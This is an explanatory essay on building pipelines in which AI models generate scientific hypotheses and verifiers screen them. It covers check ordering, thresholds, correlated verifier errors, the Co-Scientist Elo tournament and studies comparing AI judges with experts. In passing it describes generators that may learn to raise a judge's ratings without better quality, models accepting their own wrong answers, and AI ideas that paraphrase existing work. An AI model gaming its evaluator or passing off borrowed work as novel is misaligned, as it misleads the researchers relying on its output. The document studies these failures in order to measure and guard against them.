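Even the ordinary rule fails on the largest dataset. Larivière and Costas (2016), in *How Many Is Too Many?*, measured the share of each researcher's papers that reached the most cited 1% in their field, for 28 million researchers. Among medical and life scientists who first published in the early 1980s, the share was generally below 1% for those with fewer than ten papers and 2% to 3% for those with more than 200. Among those who first published between 2009 and 2013, the share rose until about 15 papers and then fell. Sandström and van den Besselaar (2016),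 in *Quantity and/or Quality?*, studied 48,000 researchers in Sweden and also found that prolific researchers were more likely to write highly cited papers. One explanation is that well-known authors attract citations and collaborators, in which case the extra hits come partly from fame rather than better ideas.

Simonton has largely withdrawn the rule as a test of his theory. He says he introduced it in 1985 by moving from individual thoughts, which Campbell had written about, to finished works, and that this move had no real justification. A published paper contains many ideas that its author has already selected. Simonton still expects more ideas to yield more good ones, but no longer thinks the theory requires a constant ratio.

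### Equal odds for a machine

An AI generator's raw candidates are more like the thoughts Campbell described than like published papers, so a hit ratio from scientists' careers can't serve as the generator's base rate.

In one respect, though, the rule holds more exactly for language models than for people. If someone samples a model repeatedly with the same prompt and settings, and it has no memory of earlier attempts, each output is an independent draw from the same distribution. The expected number of correct outputs is then proportional to the number of attempts.

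Hits stop rising in proportion to attempts once repeats are excluded, because generating the same correct hypothesis again adds no new discovery. The proportionality also fails if the system learns from its results. Simonton notes that a procedure in which each attempt corrects the last one's error is no longer blind, and its later attempts should be better. Changing the prompt, the model or the sampling settings gives a new distribution with its own hit ratio. A builder therefore has to measure the ratio at each level of adventurousness, and should count only distinct hits.

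### Novel papers have more variable outcomes

Sociologists of science have studied adventurousness more directly, by measuring how unusual a combination of prior work a paper draws on. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, did this for 17.9 million papers. They compared how often each pair of journals was cited together with how often it would be if citations were shuffled. A paper counted as novel if its most unusual pairs were rarer than chance, and as conventional if its typical pair was more common, relative to chance, than the median paper's, so a paper could be both.

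"Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact" (Uzzi et al., 2013) defined a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited. The hit rate was 9.1% for papers that were both novel and conventional, 5.8% for those that were only conventional, 5.3% for those that were only novel, and 2.1% for those that were neither. So papers were most likely to be hits when they added a few unusual combinations of earlier work to an otherwise familiar base.

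Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter measure that counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together and gives more weight to pairs that are far apart. Only about 11% of the research articles published in 2001 in a large citation database made such a pair. The most novel papers had more variable citation counts than other papers in the same field. They were more likely to be among the top 1% most cited in the long run but less likely to be highly cited in the first few years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A verifier trained on early citations or journal prestige would therefore reject some of the best novel work.

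These studies include only published work, which hides the worst failures. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to allow for this. They built a network of the chemicals that appear together in 6.4 million biomedical and chemical papers and classified each paper by whether it added a new link or repeated a known one. More than 60% added no new link. Innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but the researchers estimated that this did not make up for the risk of having nothing to publish. Prizewinners took such risks more often, which suggests that an occasional risk is worthwhile when the reward for an extraordinary result is large enough.

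Citations don't measure whether a paper is correct, so twice the spread in citations among novel papers doesn't imply that twice as many of them are false. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) comes closer to measuring error, because it reports repeats of 100 published psychology experiments. The more surprising the original result, the less likely it was to replicate, with a correlation of about −0.24. Base rates would predict this if surprising claims are less likely to be true to begin with. But the correlation is modest and comes from one field, and it too concerns claims that had already passed review.

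### Research ideas from language models

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from people. They recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.6 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.8, a statistically significant difference. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower on feasibility.

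The model generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 (5%) were distinct from one another, and sampling more would have added very little. An automatic ranker then chose the best of the distinct ideas.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

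One would expect this outcome if the ranker and the first reviewers were selecting partly for how good a proposal looked. A high score for novelty on paper comes from one early, unreliable stage and depends on what the reviewers happen to know. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

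These experiments mostly concerned research on AI itself, and all used models from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores may be quite different for today's models. The design is still worth copying because it follows the same ideas from proposal to result.

### Different models, similar hypotheses

Asking several models is a natural remedy when one keeps repeating itself. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5. Each model read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology* and, ten separate times per paper, proposed a new hypothesis to extend it.

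The researchers converted each hypothesis into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of pairs of embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For comparison, they also had the models infer the hypothesis behind each paper from a summary of its experiments, a task on which the models should agree.

| Pairs of hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
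|---|---|---|
| New hypotheses, same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| New hypotheses, same paper, different providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| New hypotheses, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Inferred hypotheses, same paper, different providers | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Switching providers made the hypotheses only a little less alike. The researchers also calculated a *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. In biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

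Bisht and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on human preferences, which pulls models towards answers that people find familiar. Their experiment can't establish this, because it did not compare the models with versions without that training. The prompt may also be partly responsible. It told each model to base its hypothesis on a gap or open question identified in the paper, and a paper may identify only a few. The experiment had no human group, so we don't know how similar ten scientists' hypotheses would have been under the same instructions, and it did not test whether any of the hypotheses were true. It does show that a builder who adds more models without changing anything else should expect only a small gain in diversity.

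The same narrowing may affect whole fields. Hao and co-workers, cited by Bisht and colleagues, analyzed 41.3 million papers. They found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.6%.

### When a lower average is worth it

How adventurous the generator should be depends on whether the pipeline will use all the candidates it accepts or only the best one. A company adding routine entries to a database cares about the average quality of its candidates, but a laboratory looking for one good drug mostly cares about the best candidate it can find. The laboratory may therefore do better with a generator whose candidates are worse on average but vary more in quality.

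Suppose two generators produce candidates whose quality follows a bell curve. The cautious generator's candidates average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the adventurous generator's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the expected quality of the candidate the pipeline finally picks.

| Candidates and filter | Cautious | Adventurous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate, no filter | 5.0 | 4.0 |
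| 10 candidates, perfect filter | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 candidates, perfect filter | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 100 candidates, weak filter | 5.5 | 5.0 |

With a perfect filter, the adventurous generator does better when there are four or more candidates. With the weak filter in the last row, whose scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with true quality, the cautious generator does better. For 100 candidates, the two generators perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.4. Below that, the builder would do better to improve the filter or make the generator more cautious.

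The calculation assumes that the filter works as well on novel candidates as on others. It may work less well on novel ones, as the slow recognition of novel papers suggests. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty, since scores fell after execution.

The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent. If the adventurous generator's 100 candidates are really ten ideas in ten wordings each, the expected best falls from 9.0 to 7.1, and 90 of the checks are wasted. Duplicates are therefore worth removing before any expensive stage. Varying a model's source material may also increase diversity more than changing the model. In Bisht and colleagues' experiment, ten hypotheses about ten different materials papers had a Vendi score of 6.5, compared with 3.6 for ten models reading the same paper. However, the hypotheses about different papers answered different questions, so the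 comparison is only weak evidence of what would happen if models received different information on a single question.

A pipeline could draw most candidates from a cautious generator and a fixed share from an adventurous one, labeling each candidate by its generator so that the hit ratios stay separate. The results of Uzzi and colleagues suggest mixing within a single candidate too, by having the generator change only one element of a well-tested design. If such a candidate fails, the cause is also easier to find.

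## Ordering the checks by cost and error

A laboratory can use a generator that proposes speculative hypotheses only if it can afford to reject most of them. That depends on how many reach its expensive checks, so the designer's main job is to remove false hypotheses with inexpensive checks while keeping the true ones.

### Stating each claim and removing repeats

The first step is to write each candidate as a claim that could fail, together with the observation that would refute it. "Protein X plays a role in liver scarring" is hard to refute because it is consistent with almost any result. A testable version is "Blocking protein X in cultured human liver cells reduces their collagen output by at least 30% within 48 hours", which a smaller reduction would refute. Recording both the claim and the refuting observation before running any checks prevents anyone from reinterpreting the claim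 to fit the result.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested something similar on six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. When asked whether their own answers were right, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. The researchers then had each model reduce the question to the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival one, and report what the image showed without seeing either answer. Among the accepted answers it examined, this check rejected 24% of the wrong ones and 12% of the right ones. The improvement was small, since a right answer was only about 1.2 times as likely to survive the check as a wrong one.

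The next step is to remove duplicates, which cause errors as well as expense. If the generator words one false claim in 20 ways, and a verifier with a 5% false positive rate errs independently on each, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. In *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, Woo, Qian and colleagues (2021) clustered about 124,000 RNA sequences before screening and discarded 16% as redundant.

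The check for known results should also come early, but a thorough literature search takes considerable effort, as the Aletheia run showed. A sensible compromise is to run a quick automated search on every candidate and have a specialist search the literature for the few that survive the other checks.

### Which check goes first

Suppose that in the running example of 10,000 candidates, stage one costs $1 per check and stage two costs $100. Each stage accepts 90% of true candidates and 5% of false ones, and their errors are independent. Stage one costs $10,000 and passes 585 candidates, which cost another $58,500 to check at stage two.

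| Procedure | Total cost | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Cost per true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, then stage two | $68,500 | 81 | about 25 | about $846 |
| Stage two, then stage one | $1,000,585 | 81 | about 25 | about $12,350 |
| Stage two only | $1,000,000 | 90 | 495 | about $11,100 |

Reversing the order of the checks changes only the total cost. Dropping stage one keeps nine true claims that it would have rejected, but it costs an extra $931,500, or $103,500 per true claim kept, and lets through 470 more false claims.

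The general rule for ordering checks is to divide each check's cost by the share of candidates it rejects and start with the lowest result. This can put a more expensive check first. The result is $10 for a $5 check that rejects half of the candidates and $50 for a $1 check that rejects 2% of them, so the $5 check should run first. That order costs $5.50 per candidate on average, compared with $5.90 for the reverse.

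Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove this by swapping neighbours. Let check A cost *c*_A and pass a share *p*_A of candidates, and likewise for B. Running A first costs *c*_A + *p*_A × *c*_B per candidate, and running B first costs *c*_B + *p*_B × *c*_A. The first sum is smaller exactly when

*c*_A / (1 − *p*_A) < *c*_B / (1 − *p*_B)

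Any sequence that breaks the rule contains two neighbouring checks that break it, and swapping them saves money. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the field, gives the rule as the known solution whenever a candidate must pass every test.

The proof assumes that the checks are independent. In practice, a check may reject half of the raw candidates but almost none of those that have passed an earlier check, so the designer should measure each check's rejection rate on the candidates that reach it.

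### Setting the thresholds

Most verifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the passing score. Let *V* be the value gained by accepting a true claim and *L* the loss from accepting a false one. At the last stage, a candidate with probability *q* of being true is worth accepting if *q* × *V* exceeds (1 − *q*) × *L*. If *V* and *L* are equal, the candidate only has to be more likely true than false. If *L* is ten times *V*, *q* has to exceed about 91%, so the 77% precision of the two-stage example is too low.

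At an earlier stage the threshold also depends on the price of the next check. Sending a candidate on to stage two is worthwhile if

0.90 × *q* × *V* − 0.05 × (1 − *q*) × *L* > $100

If *V* is $10,000 and false acceptances do no harm, any candidate with more than a 1.1% chance of being true is worth the $100. The cutoff rises to 6.3% if a false acceptance costs $10,000, and to 36% if it costs $100,000. Candidates that pass stage one have a 15% chance of being true on average, so stage one needs a stricter threshold if a false acceptance costs $100,000.

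The right threshold also depends on how many candidates are available. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied an AI agent that repairs real software, using a language model to score the repairs. When the agent made one attempt per problem, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded good repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates error rates from a small labelled pilot, chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two attempts and a stricter filter for four or more.

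Thresholds at different stages also affect one another, so setting them together works better. Woo and colleagues simulated 100,000 molecules passing through four stages that cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units per molecule. Of these molecules, 100 would satisfy the last stage. When the scores of neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.8, the pipeline with jointly chosen thresholds found 97 of the 100 at 10% of the cost of running the last stage on every molecule.

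A common alternative to optimising the thresholds is to pass a fixed top percentage of molecules at every stage. Keeping the top half worked nearly as well, finding 98 molecules at 16% of the full cost. Keeping the top quarter reduced the cost much further but found only 78. When the correlation between the stages' scores was 0.5, keeping the top half found 69 molecules and keeping the top quarter found 28. A fixed percentage can therefore work, but choosing the right one requires measuring how the scores are related.

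High correlation helped in this simulation because Woo and colleagues counted a molecule as a success if the last stage accepted it. A cheap stage that agrees with the last one wastes little money. But if the last stage is sometimes wrong, a cheap stage that makes the same mistakes won't correct them.

### When two checks miss the same flaw

Suppose half of the 495 false candidates that pass stage one have a flaw that stage two cannot detect. Stage two then accepts all of that half, about 248 candidates, and 5% of the rest, about 12. The accepted claims now include 81 true ones and about 260 false ones, so final precision is about 24% instead of 77%. The cost and each stage's error rate on raw candidates could be unchanged.

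Adding a third stage with the same blind spot slightly lowers precision, to 23%, because it rejects about eight true claims and only 12 false ones. A third stage that is just as accurate but errs independently would raise precision to 85%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case, in which each false candidate has its own probability of passing a check. The false candidates that survive several checks are mostly those with a high probability, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. If some false candidates always pass, precision has an upper limit that more checks cannot raise. In the running example, 2.5% of all false candidates always pass, which limits precision to 29% even if the checks never reject a true claim.

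When checks reject true claims, precision can rise and then fall as more checks are added. In one of Han's numerical cases, half the candidates are true, and on average a check accepts 67% of true candidates and 30% of false ones. Precision peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty, whereas a calculation that assumes the checks are independent gives nearly 100%. These figures are theoretical, and Han tested the estimation method only on synthetic data.

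A generator and a verifier built on the same model are likely to share blind spots. A misconception that led the model to propose a claim will probably also make the claim look right when the model checks it. Jin and colleagues measured this effect by having each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer did not help much, since it reproduced 79% of the wrong answers in the same or a compatible form.

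Using a different model reduces the overlap but does not remove it. Iyengar analysed eight language-model judges' verdicts on answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking a majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Voting lowers the precision ceiling whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger proportion than true ones, as it did here. On graduate-level science questions, the same voting method reduced false acceptances by a quarter and was well worth using.

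Han advises spending money on a different source of evidence, such as a calculation, a database or an experiment, once the overlap is large. A team can estimate the overlap by collecting false candidates from the pipeline's own generator and running the verifier on each one twice. False candidates from other generators would give a wrong estimate, because they may not fall in the blind spot.

The sample should also cover many different questions. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight answers that a small language model gave to the same prompt. By the standard formula, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), those eight verdicts carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

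### Why generating more does not raise precision

If the generator in the running example produced 100,000 candidates instead of 10,000, stage one would accept 900 true ones and 4,950 false ones, and precision would still be 15%. Generating more candidates yields more discoveries, but it doesn't change the proportion of errors if the generator, the questions and the verifier stay the same.

Many AI systems generate several answers to one question and return one that passes. Iyengar shows that, if the system picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance that it returns a correct one is

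precision × (1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*)

where *N* is the number of answers generated and *A* is the share that the verifier accepts. In the example *A* is 5.85%, so the chance is 7% with ten answers and 15.3% with a hundred, and it can never exceed 15.4%. Experiments show a similar plateau. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples rose above 95%, but the methods for picking the correct one stopped improving at around 100 samples.

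In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of varying ability write at least 200 programs for each task in a standard benchmark. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

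Extra attempts sometimes reduced precision because a model solves the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a false acceptance at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

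Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a higher false discovery rate, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs are wrong. Iyengar later found that stronger models have a higher false positive rate, meaning that a larger share of their wrong programs pass. This rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that correct programs always pass. At Iyengar's rates, 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

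The rise in the false positive rate still matters to anyone who upgrades a generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch, partly because weak models make obvious mistakes such as contradicting themselves. An error rate measured with the old generator may therefore be too low for the new one.

Generating more candidates can raise precision if it lets the designer set a stricter threshold without ending up with fewer true claims. Suppose a stricter threshold at stage one accepts 30% of true candidates and 0.3% of false ones. From 10,000 candidates it passes 30 true and about 30 false, a precision of about 50%. Getting back to 90 true claims takes 30,000 candidates.

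*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the threshold rises, precision approaches a limit set by the likelihood ratio among the highest scores. If that ratio is 100 and the base rate is 1%, the limit is about 50%. If some true candidates score above every false one, precision can reach 100%. This limit is almost impossible to predict from results at lenient thresholds, and two verifiers that perform identically with a few samples can perform very differently with many. A pilot therefore has to include the strict thresholds that the full pipeline will use.

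The benefit of repeated attempts is easier to predict when the verifier has a fixed threshold. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers, and found that error rates from a single round of checking were good predictors of the benefit of up to ten attempts.

### The top score is too high

A pipeline that keeps only its highest-scoring candidate selects for lucky scoring errors as well as quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier's score is the true quality plus an independent random error with the same standard deviation.

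| Number of candidates | Expected top score | Expected true quality of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 7.7 |

The chosen candidate gets better as the pool grows, but its score rises twice as fast. Half of its apparent lead over the average is error, so the score used to select it overstates its quality. Halving the lead gives an unbiased estimate, as does retesting the candidate with errors independent of the first test's.

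The damage is greater if a few bad candidates get extremely high scores. Suppose one false candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a near-perfect score. A pool of ten will rarely contain one, but a pool of 10,000 will contain about ten, and one of them will probably win. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) describes a mild version of this, in which a learned ranking model overrated programs that looked right but failed when run. Programs that a fast filter would have removed ranked about 31 places too high on average. Filtering before ranking was almost 12 times as fast as running the full set of tests, but about 8% less accurate.

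Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the top score worked well on competition mathematics problems but badly on science questions, even with the same scorer. On the mathematics problems, this method picked a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On the science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge.

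### A test of stricter verification

In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) preregistered the prediction that a stricter verifier would produce better discoveries. They tested it on scheduling factory orders and on deciding how much computing work vehicles should hand over to roadside units.

For each problem, they ran 100 sessions in which a language model proposed 20 decision rules, and paired each session with 20 randomly chosen rules. They filtered the same rules at three levels of strictness: a minimal check, the full set of constraints, and the full set plus a stress test. At each level, they took the surviving rule that had done best on training data and scored it once on new data. The table shows the language model's average lead over the random rules, measured on a different scale for each problem.

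| Problem | Minimal check | Full constraints | Full constraints and stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory orders | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Vehicles | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The rise for factory orders was not statistically significant, but the fall for vehicles was. The full constraints led to the same choice as the minimal check in 199 of the 200 pairs. The stress test changed some choices. In one vehicle session, it rejected two of the five remaining rules, including one that would have scored 0.52 on new data. The rule that replaced it scored zero.

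Chen and colleagues suggest that a more varied pool of candidates would help more than a stricter filter. Adding the random rules to the language model's pool improved the results for factory orders by 1.52 points but did not improve those for vehicles. They had not planned this analysis, and have registered a new experiment to test the idea.

The generator was a very small model with half a billion parameters, and its best rule lost to the best random one about half the time, so the result may not hold for a generator with better or more varied candidates. The strictest filter was also not very strict. On a separate set of test rules, it rejected 11% of those for factory orders and 36% of those for vehicles, where the minimal check rejected 35%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against strict verification in general. It better supports recording how often each check changes the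 final choice, because a check that rejects nothing new costs money wherever it comes in the sequence.

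## Using AI models to screen candidates

The cheapest check that works on almost any claim is to ask a language model what is wrong with it. A model used this way is called an *AI judge*. It needs neither a laboratory nor a formal version of the claim, so it often serves as an early stage in fields such as biology, where few other checks can handle thousands of hypotheses affordably. However, it may make the same mistakes as the model that generated the hypothesis, and it agrees with experts less often than a pipeline's builder would hope.

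### Ways to build a judge

The simplest judge scores each candidate against a *rubric*, which lists the qualities that matter and describes what each score means. Another kind uses pairwise comparison, reading two candidates and picking the better one. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to compare 15 language models on 988 cases in which each model had to form hypotheses from inconclusive evidence. The rubric rated six qualities from 1 to 5, and the models' scores differed by less than one point. Pairwise comparison separated the models clearly, and its results agreed well with human experts' judgements.

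A judge's choice can depend on which candidate it reads first, so Zhong and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the verdicts. The judge could call one candidate significantly better or slightly better, or call the two equal, and a statistical model turned the verdicts into ratings.

A third method measures how predictable a model finds the wording of a hypothesis, given the background and the research question, instead of asking for the model's opinion. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested this on 1,323 papers, each with its real hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives. GPT-5, asked to rank all 16, put the real one first 16.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. Seven smaller open-weight models, scored by predictability, put it first 33.0% of the time overall. The best of the 14 combinations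 of model and formula reached 53.1%, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results. The method also gives its best scores to the least surprising hypotheses, which is a drawback for anyone seeking discoveries.

Judges can also write critiques, which a generator then uses to revise its candidates. Co-Scientist, a system Google built on its Gemini models to propose and rank hypotheses, has an elaborate version of this process. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a first review that discards obviously flawed or familiar hypotheses without consulting sources. A full review then searches the literature. A deeper one splits the hypothesis into assumptions, splits those again, and judges each piece separately. If a piece is wrong, the reviewer decides whether the hypothesis depends on it or whether a revision could fix it.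 *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that also divides a claim into minimal conditions and compares each with the available evidence, but can decline to give a verdict.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which describes the system for a general audience, says that the system uses most of its computation for verification. It searches the web and consults databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins. When Gottweis and colleagues tested each component's contribution, they found that giving the reviewer search tools prevented it from endorsing hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible.

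### Co-Scientist's tournament

Hypotheses that survive review enter a tournament. Matches between top-ranked hypotheses are simulated debates over several turns, after which the judge picks a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single-turn comparison. The system is more likely to match similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and highly ranked ones.

The tournament uses *Elo ratings*, which chess federations use to rank players. A new hypothesis starts at 1,200. Before a match between A and B, the ratings imply that A will win with probability

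*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. Afterwards, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the steps. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is compared with one rated 1,400, and *K* is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because a loss was the more likely result given the ratings.

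| Result | New hypothesis | Established hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Newcomer wins | 1,224 | 1,376 |
| Newcomer loses | 1,192 | 1,408 |

This calculation uses only results from within the tournament. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200, and in each match one gains what the other loses, so the average stays at 1,200 as long as none leaves the pool, even if every hypothesis is brilliant or every one is false. A rating therefore measures how a hypothesis fared against its rivals according to one judge.

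### Does a high rating mean a hypothesis is right?

Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and found that hypotheses it produced later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. They interpret this as improving quality. But the system summarises the tournament's debates and adds the lessons to the generator's instructions, so later hypotheses would probably score better even if the generator had only learned what raises the judge's ratings.

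Human experts' rankings modestly support the ratings. For 11 biomedical goals, the experts who had set the goals ranked the outputs of four AI systems, including Co-Scientist, without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best. This is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking, and the researchers say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

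Google's researchers also tried the ratings on graduate-level science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is direct evidence of a link between rating and correctness, but only for questions that existing knowledge can settle. Several of the system's drug suggestions did inhibit leukaemia cells in the laboratory, but experts had chosen them from near the top of the ranking, so the results don't show whether the rating predicts success for new hypotheses. Finding out would require testing hypotheses from the bottom of the ranking as well.

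### A survey of preprint authors

A larger study asked how well AI judges agree with the people who know a problem best. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and invited their authors to judge hypotheses about their own research questions. The procedure had four steps:

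1. A language model extracted each paper's scientific puzzle, the background to it, and the authors' own hypotheses.
2. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence that came too close to those hypotheses.
3. Each of 26 language models read only the puzzle and background, and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.
4. The authors received the five most distinct AI hypotheses for their paper and rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

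Bao and colleagues chose preprint servers whose full texts rarely appear in training data, so that models would be less likely to simply recall the preprint authors' answers. Participants had to pass a test on the meaning of the ratings. After excluding careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

The models that generated hypotheses rarely proposed a *null hypothesis*, which in this study means a prediction that an expected effect is absent, such as "A has no effect on B". Authors proposed nulls in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, none of the models did. Giving the models more of the paper, or access to the web, did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models propose few nulls because they learn from a literature that rarely publishes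 null results. Training on human preferences seems a less likely cause, since models without it did not consistently propose more nulls.

A verifier can accept only the claims it receives. A builder could have a program write the null version of each candidate, but most would be dull, because the absence of an effect is interesting only where people expected an effect.

The survey also compares the models' hypotheses with human ones, which Bisht and colleagues' experiment on similar hypotheses did not do. Models that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses roughly as diverse as the authors' own, while other models' hypotheses clustered together.

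### What the experts' ratings measure

The survey's expert ratings are opinions, including the rating for "probability of being true", which scientists gave after reading a sentence or two. Nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, so an AI judge that reproduced the ratings perfectly would also reproduce the scientists' mistakes.

Scientists gave higher ratings for probability and feasibility to hypotheses that resembled their own, and were more willing to pursue them. When deciding what to pursue, they gave probability more than twice as much weight as novelty. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated them no less novel, feasible or probable. Everyone knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the survey can't show whether a low rating reflects a scientist's opinion of the idea or of AI.

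Even so, low agreement with the experts is a bad sign for an AI judge, because these scientists had spent months on the problem and often had unpublished results. Trusting a judge that disagrees with them requires some other evidence that it is right.

### How far AI judges agreed with the experts

Bao and colleagues gave the same rubric to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' ratings on any quality. At 0.35, a judge's score accounts for about 12% of the variation in expert ratings. In the earlier comparison of a cautious and an adventurous generator, the adventurous one was worth using only if the filter's correlation with true quality exceeded about 0.4. These judges fall below that threshold even if we treat the experts' ratings as true quality.

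The main problem was that the judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale, whereas experts used the extremes and scored weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to give extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale. With a pass mark of 6 out of 9, nearly every candidate may therefore pass.

The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 with DeepSeek R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 with Gemini. In Zhong and colleagues' contest, hypotheses extracted from the experts' own documents ranked below those of three language models. Neither result proves bias toward AI hypotheses, because Bao's scientists did not rate human hypotheses for comparison, and the blinded human reviewers in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's experiment also found a model's ideas more novel on paper. If judges do favor AI hypotheses, and every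 candidate comes from AI and gets the same bonus, the ranking would not change, but more candidates would pass a fixed threshold. In a mixed pool, the bonus would also push out human ideas.

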